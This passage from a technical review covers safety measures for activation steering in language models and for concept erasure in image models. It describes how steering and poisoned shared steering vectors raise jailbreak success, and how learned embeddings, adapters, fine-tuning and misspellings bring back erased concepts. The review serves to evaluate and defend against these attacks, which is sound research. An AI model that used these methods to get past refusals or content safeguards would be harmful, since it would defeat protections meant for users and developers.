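| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% (43.5%) | 35.0% (63.5%) | 33.6% (61.4%) | 15.7% (29.5%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% (20.6%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 7.5% (20.3%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% (4.7%) | 12.5% (51.2%) | 10.8% (51.4%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Projection removed about 45 percent of the added risk in Qwen2.5-14B and 13 to 15 percent in the other two models. The learned correction removed all of it in both Qwen models and most of it in Llama. It also worked against the three attacks it had not been trained on.

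A service that lets users choose the steering trait and strength has to plan for the worst case rather than the average. Li and Kasneci write that their corrected vectors never raised attack success more than 5 points above the unsteered model, at any strength or under any attack, but that holds only after averaging over the three traits. With the corrected corrigibility vector at the highest strength, one attack succeeded against Llama 12.5 points more often than without steering. The correction still helped a great deal, since the uncorrected vector had added 47.2 points.

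The corrected vectors mostly kept their intended effects. On average they retained 105 percent of the original effect in Qwen2.5-7B, 113 percent in Llama and 88 percent in Qwen2.5-14B. When the researchers steered Qwen2.5-14B toward a trait, as in the table, only about 75 percent remained, so part of that model's good result came from weaker steering. A stricter limit might have avoided this. With the power-seeking vector, the strictest limit kept 93 percent of the effect and still brought attack success 2.7 points below the unsteered model. The loosest limit kept 40 percent of the effect and lowered attack success by only another 1.3 points.

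False refusals stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered rate, even on harmless questions that sound dangerous. In a test on Llama, they rose by 13 points without the false-refusal limit and by 50 without either limit, although the version with neither limit had the lowest attack success rate.

The method also worked on a vector that made answers shorter, which is closer to what a customer might want. The original vector raised Qwen2.5-7B's average attack success rate 8.0 points above the unsteered rate. The corrected vector brought it 12.3 points below the unsteered rate, and the answers were just as short.

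Each correction took 90 to 120 minutes on a data-center graphics chip, and reusing one on a new vector works less well. Li and Kasneci averaged the directions they had learned for three traits and removed the result from the vector for a fourth trait, sycophancy. This cut the increase in attack success from 10.6 to 4.7 points, whereas a correction made for the sycophancy vector brought the rate 5.5 points below the unsteered level. Correcting a menu of fifty vectors would be practical, but correcting every vector that users invent or combine would not. The method's inventors ran these tests themselves, on models with at most 14 billion parameters. Several defenses for fine-tuning did well in their inventors' tests but much worse when outsiders tested them.

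### Goodfire's public steering service

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, offered steering to the public through an API. Its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* explains that users could turn a model's SAE features up or down themselves, or describe a behavior and let the software choose the features. According to McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, the company removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behavior. It also filtered user inputs and model outputs, and vetted safety researchers who asked to study the removed features.

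Goodfire removed about 30 percent of the features for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5 percent of those for Llama 3.3 70B. Both figures include dead features, which are inactive and useless for steering, so they don't show how many features Goodfire considered harmful or whether the smaller model had more of them. In February 2026 Goodfire announced that it had deprecated the API, but gave no reason.

Withholding features by their labels is a sensible start, but not enough. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* points out that a label can accurately describe the text in which a feature is active and still fail to predict the effect of steering with it. For example, a moderator going by labels would have no reason to remove Korznikov and colleagues' feature for words like "might".

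Many features also affect refusal. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) selected 300 features in Llama-3.1-8B that responded more to safety-related prompts than to neutral ones. Turning up any one of them far enough raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points. The researchers did not systematically test turning features down, but they saw large drops in refusals when they did so in another model.

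A provider could withhold all 300 features and lose only 0.2 percent of that model's 131,072. Finding the harmful features with harmless-sounding labels would be much harder. Testing every feature on 100 harmful requests, at a single strength, would mean generating about 13 million answers. The provider might then have to withhold a large share of the catalog, since at least a third of the features that Korznikov and colleagues tested repeatedly led to harmful answers. Goodfire's filters on requests and answers were probably the more important protection, because they don't depend on knowing in advance which features are dangerous.

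### Steering only when it is needed

Instead of changing the vector, a provider can control when the software applies it. In conditional steering, the activation becomes

*h*′ = *h* + *g*(*h*)*mv*

where *g*(*h*) is 1 if the activations meet some condition and 0 if they don't. The condition might be that the request looks harmful. According to *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, Lee and colleagues proposed this in 2024 after finding that steering toward refusal could make a model worse at other tasks.

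That paper's results show why a condition would help. Turning up a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, raised refusals of harmful requests from 58 to 91 percent. But it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 6 to 41 percent and lowered the MMLU score from 69 to 59 percent. Suppose a condition switched this steering on for 90 percent of harmful requests and 5 percent of harmless ones. If steering affected those requests as much as the others, the model would refuse about 87 percent of harmful requests and 8 percent of harmless ones. In practice the false refusals would probably be somewhat higher, because the harmless requests that triggered the condition would tend to be ones that sound alarming.

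For a customer's own vector, such as one for a writing style, the provider would switch the steering off when a request looks harmful. The original model would then handle the request with its refusals intact. This should work for plainly worded harmful requests. But Goyal and Daumé found that disguised harmful requests produce activations similar to those of harmless ones, so the software would probably leave the steering on for many disguised requests.

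### Predicting side effects

Steering can cause problems unrelated to refusals, such as factual errors. When Goodfire steered Llama 3.3 70B to talk like a pirate about the Andromeda galaxy, the model's answers became less accurate as the steering strength increased. At one setting, every factual claim was wrong, yet an AI judge still gave the answer a high score for coherence and pirate style. A provider that checks only whether a steering vector has its advertised effect would miss these errors.

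Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured side effects across 67 behaviors in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They steered each model with every vector that reliably produced its intended behavior, about 50 per model, and had another AI score the answers for all 67 behaviors. On average, each vector significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviors. These changes were typically small, 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, but the largest exceeded one point.

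They then tried to predict the changes from ordinary answers, without steering the model. A linear map, *W*, estimates what an added vector will have become a few layers later. For each behavior, a probe *p* estimates from the activations at that later layer how strongly the behavior is present. The predicted effect of vector *v* on the behavior is

(*Wv*) · *p*

The sign of the result predicts whether steering will strengthen the behavior (positive) or weaken it (negative). For the tenth of effects predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction. The method needed only one or two thousand unsteered answers per model, while the full measurements needed about 128,000 steered answers.

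Because the tool gets at least a fifth of these directions wrong, it can't be used to certify a vector as safe. It can help a provider decide what to test first, but it was worse at finding the largest effects than a simple list of the behaviors that steering tends to disturb most.

Ong and colleagues also found that a vector's overlap with the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusal, which conflicts with the results of Li and colleagues. The correlation was close to zero in two versions of the analysis and 0.24 in a third, which is too weak to mean much with 26 vectors. But Ong and colleagues checked this only on Gemma-3-4B, a small model, and the only clear exception in Li and colleagues' main test was also their smallest model. Ong and colleagues also measured refusal with borderline requests, while Li and colleagues saw the strongest relationship with attacks. Differences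 in the models and tests may therefore explain part of the conflict.

A stronger argument against relying on overlap in general is that overlap between two vectors is symmetric, but the side effects of steering with them often aren't. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26 percent had opposite effects like these. Low overlap with the refusal direction is therefore poor evidence that a vector is safe.

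### Vectors from other people

Many users download vectors, or the example texts for computing them, from strangers. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* tested how much harm a malicious contributor could do by making small changes to those texts. Vectors computed from the altered texts for harmless purposes, such as answering in Spanish or in lowercase, produced attack success rates of 20 to 55 percent on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. With the original texts, the rates were below 11 percent in seven of eight cases and 25 percent in the other. The altered vectors still worked about as well as the originals for their advertised purposes.

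Recomputing a steering vector from its published examples can confirm that the two match, but it can't reveal a problem in the examples. When the researchers asked an AI model to look for harmful or manipulated texts, it flagged 17 of the 960 altered ones. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, audited eight steering libraries and found that none used digital signatures or otherwise verified shared files. Signatures would let users confirm who published a vector and that nobody had changed it since, but not that it was harmless to begin with.

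Projection worked much better here than in Li and colleagues' audit, removing on average about 82 percent of the difference in attack success between the altered and original vectors. But the two figures measure different things, and the attacker in this study had deliberately placed the harm along the refusal direction, where projection could remove it. When the researchers limited how far the attacker could turn one of the vectors against refusal, the attack lost nearly all its effect. They didn't test attacks along other directions, and Korznikov and colleagues' harmful features had almost no overlap with the refusal direction. Users therefore still need to test the steered model with harmful requests before relying on a downloaded vector.

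## What brings an erased concept back in an image model?

Image models have no refusal behavior to undo, so the equivalent failure is the return of a concept their developers erased. If a company removes Van Gogh's style from a model before publishing it, a user may be able to restore the style by searching for a new input embedding or training an adapter. With some erasure methods, erased content can also return after fine-tuning on pictures that don't show it. How easily the content returns in each case depends on what the erasure changed.

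### Two ways to erase a concept

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a 2023 method that many later studies use for comparison, fine-tunes a model against one concept. As Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) explain in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, it aims to give each image *x* a new probability:

*P*(new)(*x*) ∝ *P*(*x*) / *P*(*c* | *x*)^η

Here *P*(*x*) is the original model's probability of producing the image, *P*(*c* | *x*) is the probability that the image shows the concept *c*, and η sets the strength of the erasure. A picture that plainly looks like a Van Gogh has a high *P*(*c* | *x*), so dividing by it makes that picture less likely.

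A diffusion model predicts noise and doesn't compute these probabilities, but the goal translates into a target for its predictions. When the prompt names the concept, ESD trains the model to predict

ε(no prompt) − η[ε(concept) − ε(no prompt)]

Both predictions in the formula come from a frozen copy of the original model. The bracket measures how the concept's name changes the prediction, and the minus sign reverses that change. If one value in the prediction is 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with "Van Gogh", then η = 1 gives a target of −0.1. After training, the name moves the picture away from Van Gogh's style instead of toward it. The ESD-x variant changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture, while ESD-u changes the remaining layers of the denoising network.

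Unified Concept Editing (UCE) edits the layers that read the text directly, without gradual training. In cross-attention, matrices convert each word's embedding into the vectors that the developing picture uses. For each such matrix, UCE finds the new version *W* that minimizes

Σ ‖*We* − *v*‖² + Σ ‖*Wp* − *W*(old)*p*‖²

The first sum covers the embeddings *e* that the developer wants to erase. For each one, *v* is the output the old matrix gave for a harmless replacement, such as "art" in place of "Van Gogh". The second sum covers embeddings *p* whose output should stay the same. An exact formula gives the solution, so the edit is fast. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), erasing parachutes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 1.4 seconds with UCE and about three and a half hours with ESD. *Unified Concept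 Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced UCE, reports erasing up to 100 concepts while the model performed about as well as before on a standard set of captions.

Some methods guide sampling away from the concept without changing the weights. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (2026) audits this kind of erasure alongside ESD and UCE.

The ESD and UCE formulas specify what the model should do when it receives the embeddings of certain words, but neither covers embeddings that don't correspond to any word.

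### Searching for another embedding

Textual inversion, which Gal and colleagues designed for personalizing image models, can exploit this gap. It takes a few pictures of something and finds the embedding

*v*\* = the *v* that minimizes the average of ‖ε − ε(*z*ₜ, *v*, *t*)‖²

The software adds noise ε to the compressed code of a picture, which gives *z*ₜ, and uses the frozen model to predict that noise with *v* in the prompt. It then adjusts *v* to reduce the prediction error, and repeats this with other pictures and amounts of noise. The developers minimized the same error when they trained the model, but here only *v* changes.

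The text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. These embeddings are isolated points in a continuous space. Breaking the link between "Van Gogh" and his style changes how the model responds near a few of those points. The layers that produce swirling skies and thick brushstrokes may be nearly intact, and an embedding elsewhere in the space may still activate them.

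Pham and colleagues tested seven erasure methods from 2023, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, and generated 500 pictures of each, first with the object's name and then with a learned embedding. The table shows how often an image classifier recognized the object. The average for the original model was 77.9 percent.

| Erasure method | With the object's name | With a learned embedding |
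|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04% | 45.5% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Negative Prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 23.0% | 79.5% |

The last two methods guide the sampling, and the researchers had to adapt the search to get past them. For art styles, 50 people rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that a picture matched an artist's real work. The average rating rose from 1.31 with the artist's name to 3.7 with a learned embedding.

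Pham and colleagues conclude that erasure works much like input filtering, in that it protects against the concept's name and similar prompts, but other embeddings can still produce the concept. They also found that embeddings learned on an erased model produced the same concept in the original model. This fits their view, because the same embedding would be less likely to work in both models if the erased model had relearned the concept in a new form.

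When textual inversion reproduces an erased concept well, this is evidence that the model still has most of what it needs to draw that concept. The researchers tested whether textual inversion could also produce things a model had never learned. They trained two small models on handwritten digits and left one digit out of the second model's training data. Textual inversion worked much worse for the missing digit. It also worked worse in Stable Diffusion for concepts that were probably absent from the training data.

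The paper overstates its result in saying that the search fully circumvented all seven methods. After Forget-Me-Not had erased churches and English springer spaniels, the classifier recognized neither in any of the pictures made with learned embeddings. Chain saws reappeared in only 0.2 percent. But parachutes, erased by the same method, rose from 2.0 to 93.4 percent. Results differ widely between objects, which the averages don't show, so a developer who tested only one or two objects could badly misjudge a method.

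### Adapters and Van Gogh's style

Textual inversion can only use what the erased model can still do, while a LoRA adapter, the small set of added weights described earlier for language models, can also add something new. Li and colleagues tested whether adapters could restore Van Gogh's style to six versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with the style erased by a different method. For each version, they briefly trained an adapter on pictures in the style and left the model's own weights unchanged.

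They report an erasure rate, which is the share of generated pictures in which a detector does not find the erased concept:

erasure rate = 1 − (pictures that show the concept / all pictures)

If the detector finds Van Gogh's style in 20 of 200 pictures, the erasure rate is 90 percent. This figure means little without the model's rate before erasure, because a model may fail to draw something for unrelated reasons. Before erasure, the rate for Van Gogh was 0 percent in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but 32.5 percent in the newer Stable Diffusion 3.

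After the adapter training, four of the models, including those erased with ESD and UCE, had erasure rates between 1.5 and 18.5 percent. ESD had started at 90 percent, while UCE had started at only 43.5 percent and so could not fall as far. The researchers' own method, CeFlune, started highest, at 99 percent, and fell to zero. AdvUnlearn held up far better than the others, dropping from 92 to 72.5 percent.

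One possible reason is that AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder, while the researchers attached their adapters to the denoising network. The adapters may have had trouble compensating for a change in a part of the model they didn't modify. If so, AdvUnlearn may be less resistant to other kinds of adapter. The test also covered only one style.

Li and colleagues see this reversibility as useful because the reasons for erasing a concept can change. For example, a company that later licensed an artist's work could restore the style with little effort, but so could anyone else who has the weights, even without a license.

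Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, found that ordinary personalization could also bring back erased objects. They used a common technique that fine-tunes an image model on a few pictures and ties them to a rare word. Afterward, a classifier's average recognition rate for the ten erased objects rose from 0.5 to 47.0 percent in models erased with ESD, and from 11.2 to 58.3 percent in models erased with UCE. They timed the recovery of one object, which took about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card. They call it a paradox that erasure is meant to stop a model from drawing certain things while personalization lets users teach it to draw whatever they like.

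The recovery was uneven here too. UCE had failed to erase golf balls, which still appeared in 68.5 percent of pictures, and personalization brought that down to 15 percent. Fine-tuning on a few pictures of an object can evidently make a model worse at drawing it, so a low figure after such training doesn't prove that the erasure was thorough.

### Concepts that return by accident

The users in these experiments wanted the concept back, but an erased concept can also return when users fine-tune a model for other purposes. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased concepts from Stable Diffusion with seven methods and then fine-tuned the models on other material, as a customer might. In one test they erased cars, ships and birds and fine-tuned on different objects. In another they erased the character Iron Man and fine-tuned on other characters. The erased concepts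 came back in several cases, an effect they call concept resurgence. The table shows how often the models generated the erased concept when prompted for it.

| Erasure method | Cars, ships and birds, before → after fine-tuning | Iron Man, before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 19.2% → 99.0% | 0% → 10.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.2% → 99.5% | 0% → 36.7% |
| SDD | 0% → 35.5% | 0% → 10.0% |
| SHS | 39.9% → 99.9% | 0% → 13.3% |
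| SalUn | 83.1% → 91.3% | 0% → 10.0% |
| MACE | 4.5% → 3.3% | 10.0% → 26.7% |
| UCE | 2.3% → 3.0% | 0% → 0% |

EraseDiff's result is the most striking, because an almost perfect erasure disappeared completely. SalUn had barely erased the objects to begin with, so its figures for them are weak evidence about resurgence. UCE was nearly unaffected. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest this is because UCE maps the concept's name directly to something more general and changes only the cross-attention layers. MACE, which combines a direct edit with fine-tuning, kept the objects out, but its rate rose from 4.2 to 39.1 percent in a further test with celebrity portraits.

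The researchers describe the fine-tuning data as unrelated to the erased concepts, but in each test both came from the same broad category. A model fine-tuned on trucks and airplanes might well recover something about cars. The problem is still realistic, because a customer who wants better pictures of vehicles would have no reason to think about a vehicle that had been erased.

Sometimes the erased concept appeared even when the prompt was for something else. After fine-tuning, one model generated a car when prompted for an airplane, although cars were the concept that had been erased. This problem occurred with the erasure methods ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD in at least one test each. A customer who checked only prompts that named the erased concept would miss it.

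Suriyakumar and colleagues explain resurgence with a simplified model in which a single matrix predicts the noise. Erasing a concept leaves the matrix unable to predict noise along certain directions. Later training pictures contain noise along those directions as well, so learning to remove it can restore some of the lost ability. They prove that the part of the training gradient that lies in the erased directions is at least

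2 √(1 − α*ₜ*) √γ

where 1 − α*ₜ* is the share of noise in the picture at step *t*, and γ measures the overlap between the new training and the erased directions. A second result shows that even a small gradient can cause a large change to the weights if the training pictures vary little along the erased directions.

The bound doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that any overlap at all makes some resurgence inevitable. They define γ as the smallest overlap between the erased concept and any direction in the new training, so if even one direction misses the concept entirely, γ is zero and the bound guarantees no resurgence. Real image models are also not linear, as the researchers acknowledge. The theory gives a plausible reason for resurgence, but the experiments are better evidence that it happens.

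Later work found that resurgence depends on the concept as well as the method. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) took models with a concept erased and fine-tuned them in ten stages, starting with material closely related to that concept and moving to less related material. They counted a concept as revived when a classifier found it in at least 30 percent of the pictures and a second measure, based on similarity, also indicated its return.

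| Erasure method | Golf ball | Van Gogh's style |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | Revived almost at once | Revived about halfway through |
| ESD-x | Revived before the halfway point | Not revived |
| UCE | Never properly erased | Not revived |
| Receler | Not revived | Not revived |

Van Gogh's style fell below the threshold for revival with UCE and ESD-x, but it still appeared in 24 percent and 19 percent of pictures, respectively. Aladawi and colleagues think an object returns sooner because a model stores it more compactly, while a style depends on many parts of the network working together. They also point out that ESD-u changes the same weights that ordinary fine-tuning updates, so later training can easily reverse the erasure. Both ideas are reasonable, but one object and one style aren't enough to confirm them. The results also conflict with an earlier study by George and colleagues. According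 to Aladawi and colleagues, that study found that fine-tuning on arbitrary concepts revived erased content with every method it examined.

UCE shows why a developer can't rely on one kind of test. It resisted harmless fine-tuning better than almost any other method, but learned embeddings and adapters easily brought erased concepts back. UCE alters the model's response to a particular name. Fine-tuning on other objects does little to reverse that change, while someone who searches for a new embedding can recover the concept without using the name.

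### Newer image models

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old model with a type of denoising network called a U-Net. Even *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (October 2026) includes mostly tests on that model and only a preliminary study on Flux. Flux and other newer image models use transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and neither the erasure methods nor the attacks transfer easily to them.

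Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, found that prompt-search attacks, which had worked on Stable Diffusion, rarely restored erased concepts in Flux. They attribute this partly to Flux's text encoder, which represents whole sentences and groups related words less neatly. But a small adapter of 3.57 megabytes brought the concepts back. The researchers conclude that erasure in Flux mostly reduces the image's attention to the concept's words and leaves the model's deeper knowledge of it in place. Their evidence covers art styles and ordinary objects as well as more sensitive material.

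Some older erasure methods have little effect on a transformer, and others damage it. Li and colleagues adapted several to Stable Diffusion 3 and measured average erasure rates over six concepts. The original model's rate was 31.4 percent, and UCE raised it only to 35.1 percent. ESD reached 95.8 percent, but made the model's images match ordinary captions much less well. When ESD erased Van Gogh's style, the matching score fell from 25.4 to 14.5, so the damage went far beyond that style. These methods might do better if their inventors adapted them to the newer model themselves.

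The problem is worse in models that process text and picture as a single sequence with the same weights. In *Z-Erase*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) applied existing methods to Z-Image, a model of this kind, and the model then produced only noise. Changing the weights to suppress a word also changed how the model drew. Blocking the model's attention to the word avoided this damage, but the block worked almost like a plain input filter, and a spelling mistake could defeat it. A model that no longer drew the Eiffel Tower on request would still draw it if the prompt said "Eiffle Tower".

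Erased concepts can survive in video models too. *PROBE* (2026) tested three erasure methods on CogVideoX-2B, a small text-to-video model. After an attempt to reactivate the erased objects, a classifier recognized them in 35.0 percent of cases for objects erased with negative prompts, 19.5 percent for a second method and 10.3 percent for T2VUnlearning. For churches erased with the second method, the classifier's top prediction was "church" 6.5 percent of the time, but "church" was among its top five predictions 37.4 percent of the time. A test that counts only the top prediction can therefore miss traces of an erased object.

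### Removed or only dormant?

Researchers draw different conclusions from these recoveries. *Rethinking the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure and a New Method* (2025) makes the strongest claim, that existing algorithms "do not remove information from diffusion models". Liu and Zhang likewise argue that ESD and UCE suppress a concept without removing the model's ability to draw it. Lu and colleagues distinguish between avoiding a concept and destroying it, and found some examples closer to avoidance and others closer to destruction.

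Some kinds of recovery are stronger evidence than others that a concept was dormant. Textual inversion is strong evidence because a single embedding has little room for new information, and the experiment with digits showed that the search does poorly when the knowledge is missing. Resurgence is also strong evidence, since the fine-tuning pictures don't show the erased concept and most of it must come from somewhere else. Training on pictures of the concept itself is much weaker evidence, because it could teach the style or object to a model that had never been trained on it. Van Gogh's style returned quickly with an adapter, which suggests that the model had retained some of it. To confirm this, researchers would have to train the same adapter on a model that had never learned the style and compare how quickly the style appears.

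Lu and colleagues applied several tests to the same erased models, covering ten objects and three art styles. One test used textual inversion. In another, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps for a picture of the concept, and the erased model ran the rest. The last column of the table shows how well each model could still draw unrelated things.

| Erasure method | Concept recognized, learned embedding | Concept recognized, finished picture | Unrelated concepts recognized |
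|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

After gradient ascent, which trains the model to become worse at producing the concept, both tests found almost no trace of it. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that no existing method removes information. But the model also became much worse at drawing other things, so general damage may partly explain the result. The second test can also overstate how much of a concept remains, because the picture that the original model began may already contain the outline of a church or a parachute.

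Even the most thorough erasure methods left traces in some cases. When Lu and colleagues added extra noise during sampling, a church reappeared in models where textual inversion had failed to recover it. They made several attempts at each picture and kept the one that best matched the concept, which makes recovery more likely. Task Vector resisted learned embeddings well, but when the researchers covered part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* and had the model fill it in, the result was still recognizable. Failing to recover a concept with one method therefore doesn't show that the concept is gone.

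The evidence suggests that UCE and ESD leave concepts dormant, at least in the older Stable Diffusion models. Destroying a concept seems possible, but it also weakens some of the model's other abilities, especially its ability to depict related concepts. After Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ESD, the styles of five other painters, including Monet and Munch, were missing from 37 percent of the pictures that should have shown them, compared with 6 percent in the original model. Unrelated objects such as apples and bicycles were as recognizable as before. Lu and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether erasing Van Gogh's style should affect Munch's, and that current methods don't give developers enough control to decide.

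## Can concept erasure survive further training?

ESD and UCE alter a model once, and their objectives don't account for what users do with it afterward. Researchers have since tried to make erasure last. Some train the model against inputs that bring the concept back, and others simulate a user's fine-tuning while they erase the concept. Developers can also leave the concept out of the original training data.

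### Training against inputs that recover the concept

Adversarial training makes an image classifier harder to fool by training it on inputs built to fool it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, applied the idea to erasure. Their method, AdvUnlearn, alternates between attack and defense. The attack looks for an altered prompt that makes the erased model behave as the original model did when asked for the concept *c*:

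*c*\* = the *c*′ near *c* that minimizes ‖ε(erased, *c*′) − ε(original, *c*)‖²

The defense then changes the weights θ to minimize

*L*(ESD)(θ, *c*\*) + γ × average of ‖ε(θ, *p*) − ε(original, *p*)‖²

The first term applies ESD's erasure to the recovered prompt rather than to the concept's name. The second term, weighted by γ, keeps the model's predictions for harmless prompts *p* close to the original ones.

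The researchers added the second term because the first one alone damaged the model. When they erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a prompt attack succeeded 73 percent of the time against plain ESD and 43 percent of the time after adversarial training. But the FID, which measures how much generated pictures differ from real ones (lower is better), rose from 18.2 to 26.5. Adding the second term lowered the FID to 19.9 but raised the attack success rate to 65 percent. Changing the text encoder instead of the denoising network gave the best compromise, with an attack success rate of 21 percent and an FID of 19.3.

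For Van Gogh's style, the same attack succeeded 2 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent against ESD. Textual inversion still succeeded 28 percent of the time for the style and 24 to 48 percent of the time for four erased objects. Zhang and colleagues note that textual inversion can also represent objects a model has never seen, so some of these results may reflect new learning rather than recovery, though the experiment with handwritten digits makes that less likely.

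Developers can move the protected text encoder into related models because it is a separate part. It lowered the attack success rate from 96 to 16 percent in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 90 to 61 percent and from 83 to 43 percent in two customized community models.

These tests all changed the model's inputs rather than training it further. Other groups have since tested AdvUnlearn, though each was promoting a competing method. Li and colleagues, who developed CeFlune, found that AdvUnlearn held up best in their adapter test for Van Gogh's style. It also damaged five other painters' styles less than ESD did, with those styles missing from 27 percent of pictures rather than 37 percent. But erasing a single object with AdvUnlearn took 53 hours on their hardware, compared with three and a half for ESD. Attacks that changed the reference image or the starting noise instead of the prompt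 succeeded about 60 percent of the time.

### Simulating the customer's training

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, built the threat of later training into the erasure itself. Their method, ResAlign, minimizes

*L*(harm)(θ) + α*R*(θ) + β[*L*(harm)(θ′) − *L*(harm)(θ)]

*L*(harm) is the negative of the model's denoising error on unsafe images, so minimizing it makes the model worse at generating them. *R* measures how much the predictions for harmless prompts have changed, and θ′ is the weights after a simulated round of fine-tuning. The bracketed term therefore measures how much unsafe ability fine-tuning restores. Booster, the defense for language models, penalizes a similar quantity.

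The difficult part is working out how a change in θ affects θ′, since an exact answer would have to trace every step of the simulated training. ResAlign instead treats fine-tuning as a compromise between fitting the customer's data and staying near the starting point:

θ′ = the *w* that minimizes *L*(customer)(*w*) + ‖*w* − θ‖² / 2γ

In a model with only one weight, the effect of θ on the final harm would be

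*g* / (1 + γ*h*)

where *g* is the slope of *L*(harm) at θ′ and *h* is the curvature of the customer's loss there. If *h* is zero, fine-tuning carries over any change that erasure makes to the weight, and the effect is the full *g*. If γ*h* is 4, the customer's data mostly determine where the weight ends up, and the effect is a fifth of *g*. The method thus concentrates on changes that later training is unlikely to overwrite. In a real model the software approximates the same calculation for all the weights together.

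ResAlign repeats the simulation with different pictures, training settings and kinds of fine-tuning, including LoRA. In one test, this variety reduced unsafe pictures more than the better gradient did. The share of unsafe pictures after fine-tuning was 22.7 percent without any of these components and 18.3 percent with the better gradient. Varying the simulated datasets brought it down to 3.2 percent, and varying the training settings as well brought it to 1.9 percent.

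For the main comparison, the researchers fine-tuned several erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on two harmless image sets, here called A and B. The table shows how often a detector found sexual content in images generated from a standard set of risky prompts. The original model's rate was 36.0 percent.

| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | After collection A | After collection B |
|---|---|---|---|
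| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% | 33.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

AdvUnlearn lost most of its effect after full fine-tuning on collection B, though it did well in the adapter test. The two tests erased different concepts, but AdvUnlearn's durability may well also depend on which parts of the model the user trains.

ResAlign also did best on the paper's other measure, which used different prompts and a different classifier, but its lead was smaller. After training on collection B, that classifier flagged 5.5 percent of ResAlign's pictures, 8.2 percent of ESD's and 12.3 percent of AdvUnlearn's, so ResAlign no longer looks several times better than ESD.

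The erasure did little harm to ordinary use, with FID rising from 16.9 to 18.2. The researchers also personalized the model with pictures of a dog, cartoon characters, faces and artworks. Its scores for learning these subjects were at most 5 percent lower than the original model's in three of the tests, and higher for the artworks. After this personalization, the erased model produced sexual content in no more than 0.5 percent of pictures, compared with at least 32 percent for the original model.

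Another drawback is that the model can return a distorted, mosaic-like picture when a prompt is harmful or merely related to something harmful. A variant that replaced *L*(harm) with ESD's gentler objective was durable but less thorough. Its share of unsafe pictures started at 6.1 percent and rose to between 8.2 and 11.8 percent after adapter training.

Li and colleagues explain ResAlign's durability by the shape of the loss. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a small random amount, the expected increase in *L*(harm) is proportional to the sum of its curvatures. Penalizing the increase therefore pushes the model toward a flat region, where small weight changes have little effect on *L*(harm). In practice, the customer's data determine the direction of the change, so the argument makes the results more plausible but doesn't guarantee that the erasure will survive fine-tuning on a particular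 dataset.

Erasure is harder to protect when users deliberately try to undo it. Mixing unsafe images into the training data weakened every method, though ResAlign weakened the least. The researchers concede that perfect resistance may be impossible, since a user can teach the model the erased content as if it were new. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) aims for erasure that withstands deliberate relearning. It reports better resistance than earlier methods against a relearning attack introduced in the same paper.

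### Immunization against a chosen concept

Instead of simulating ordinary customers, a developer can simulate someone who wants the concept back. Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, call this immunization. They look for weights that are a bad starting point for learning one chosen concept:

maximize *L*(θ, φ\*) over θ, where φ\* = the φ that minimizes *L*(θ, φ)

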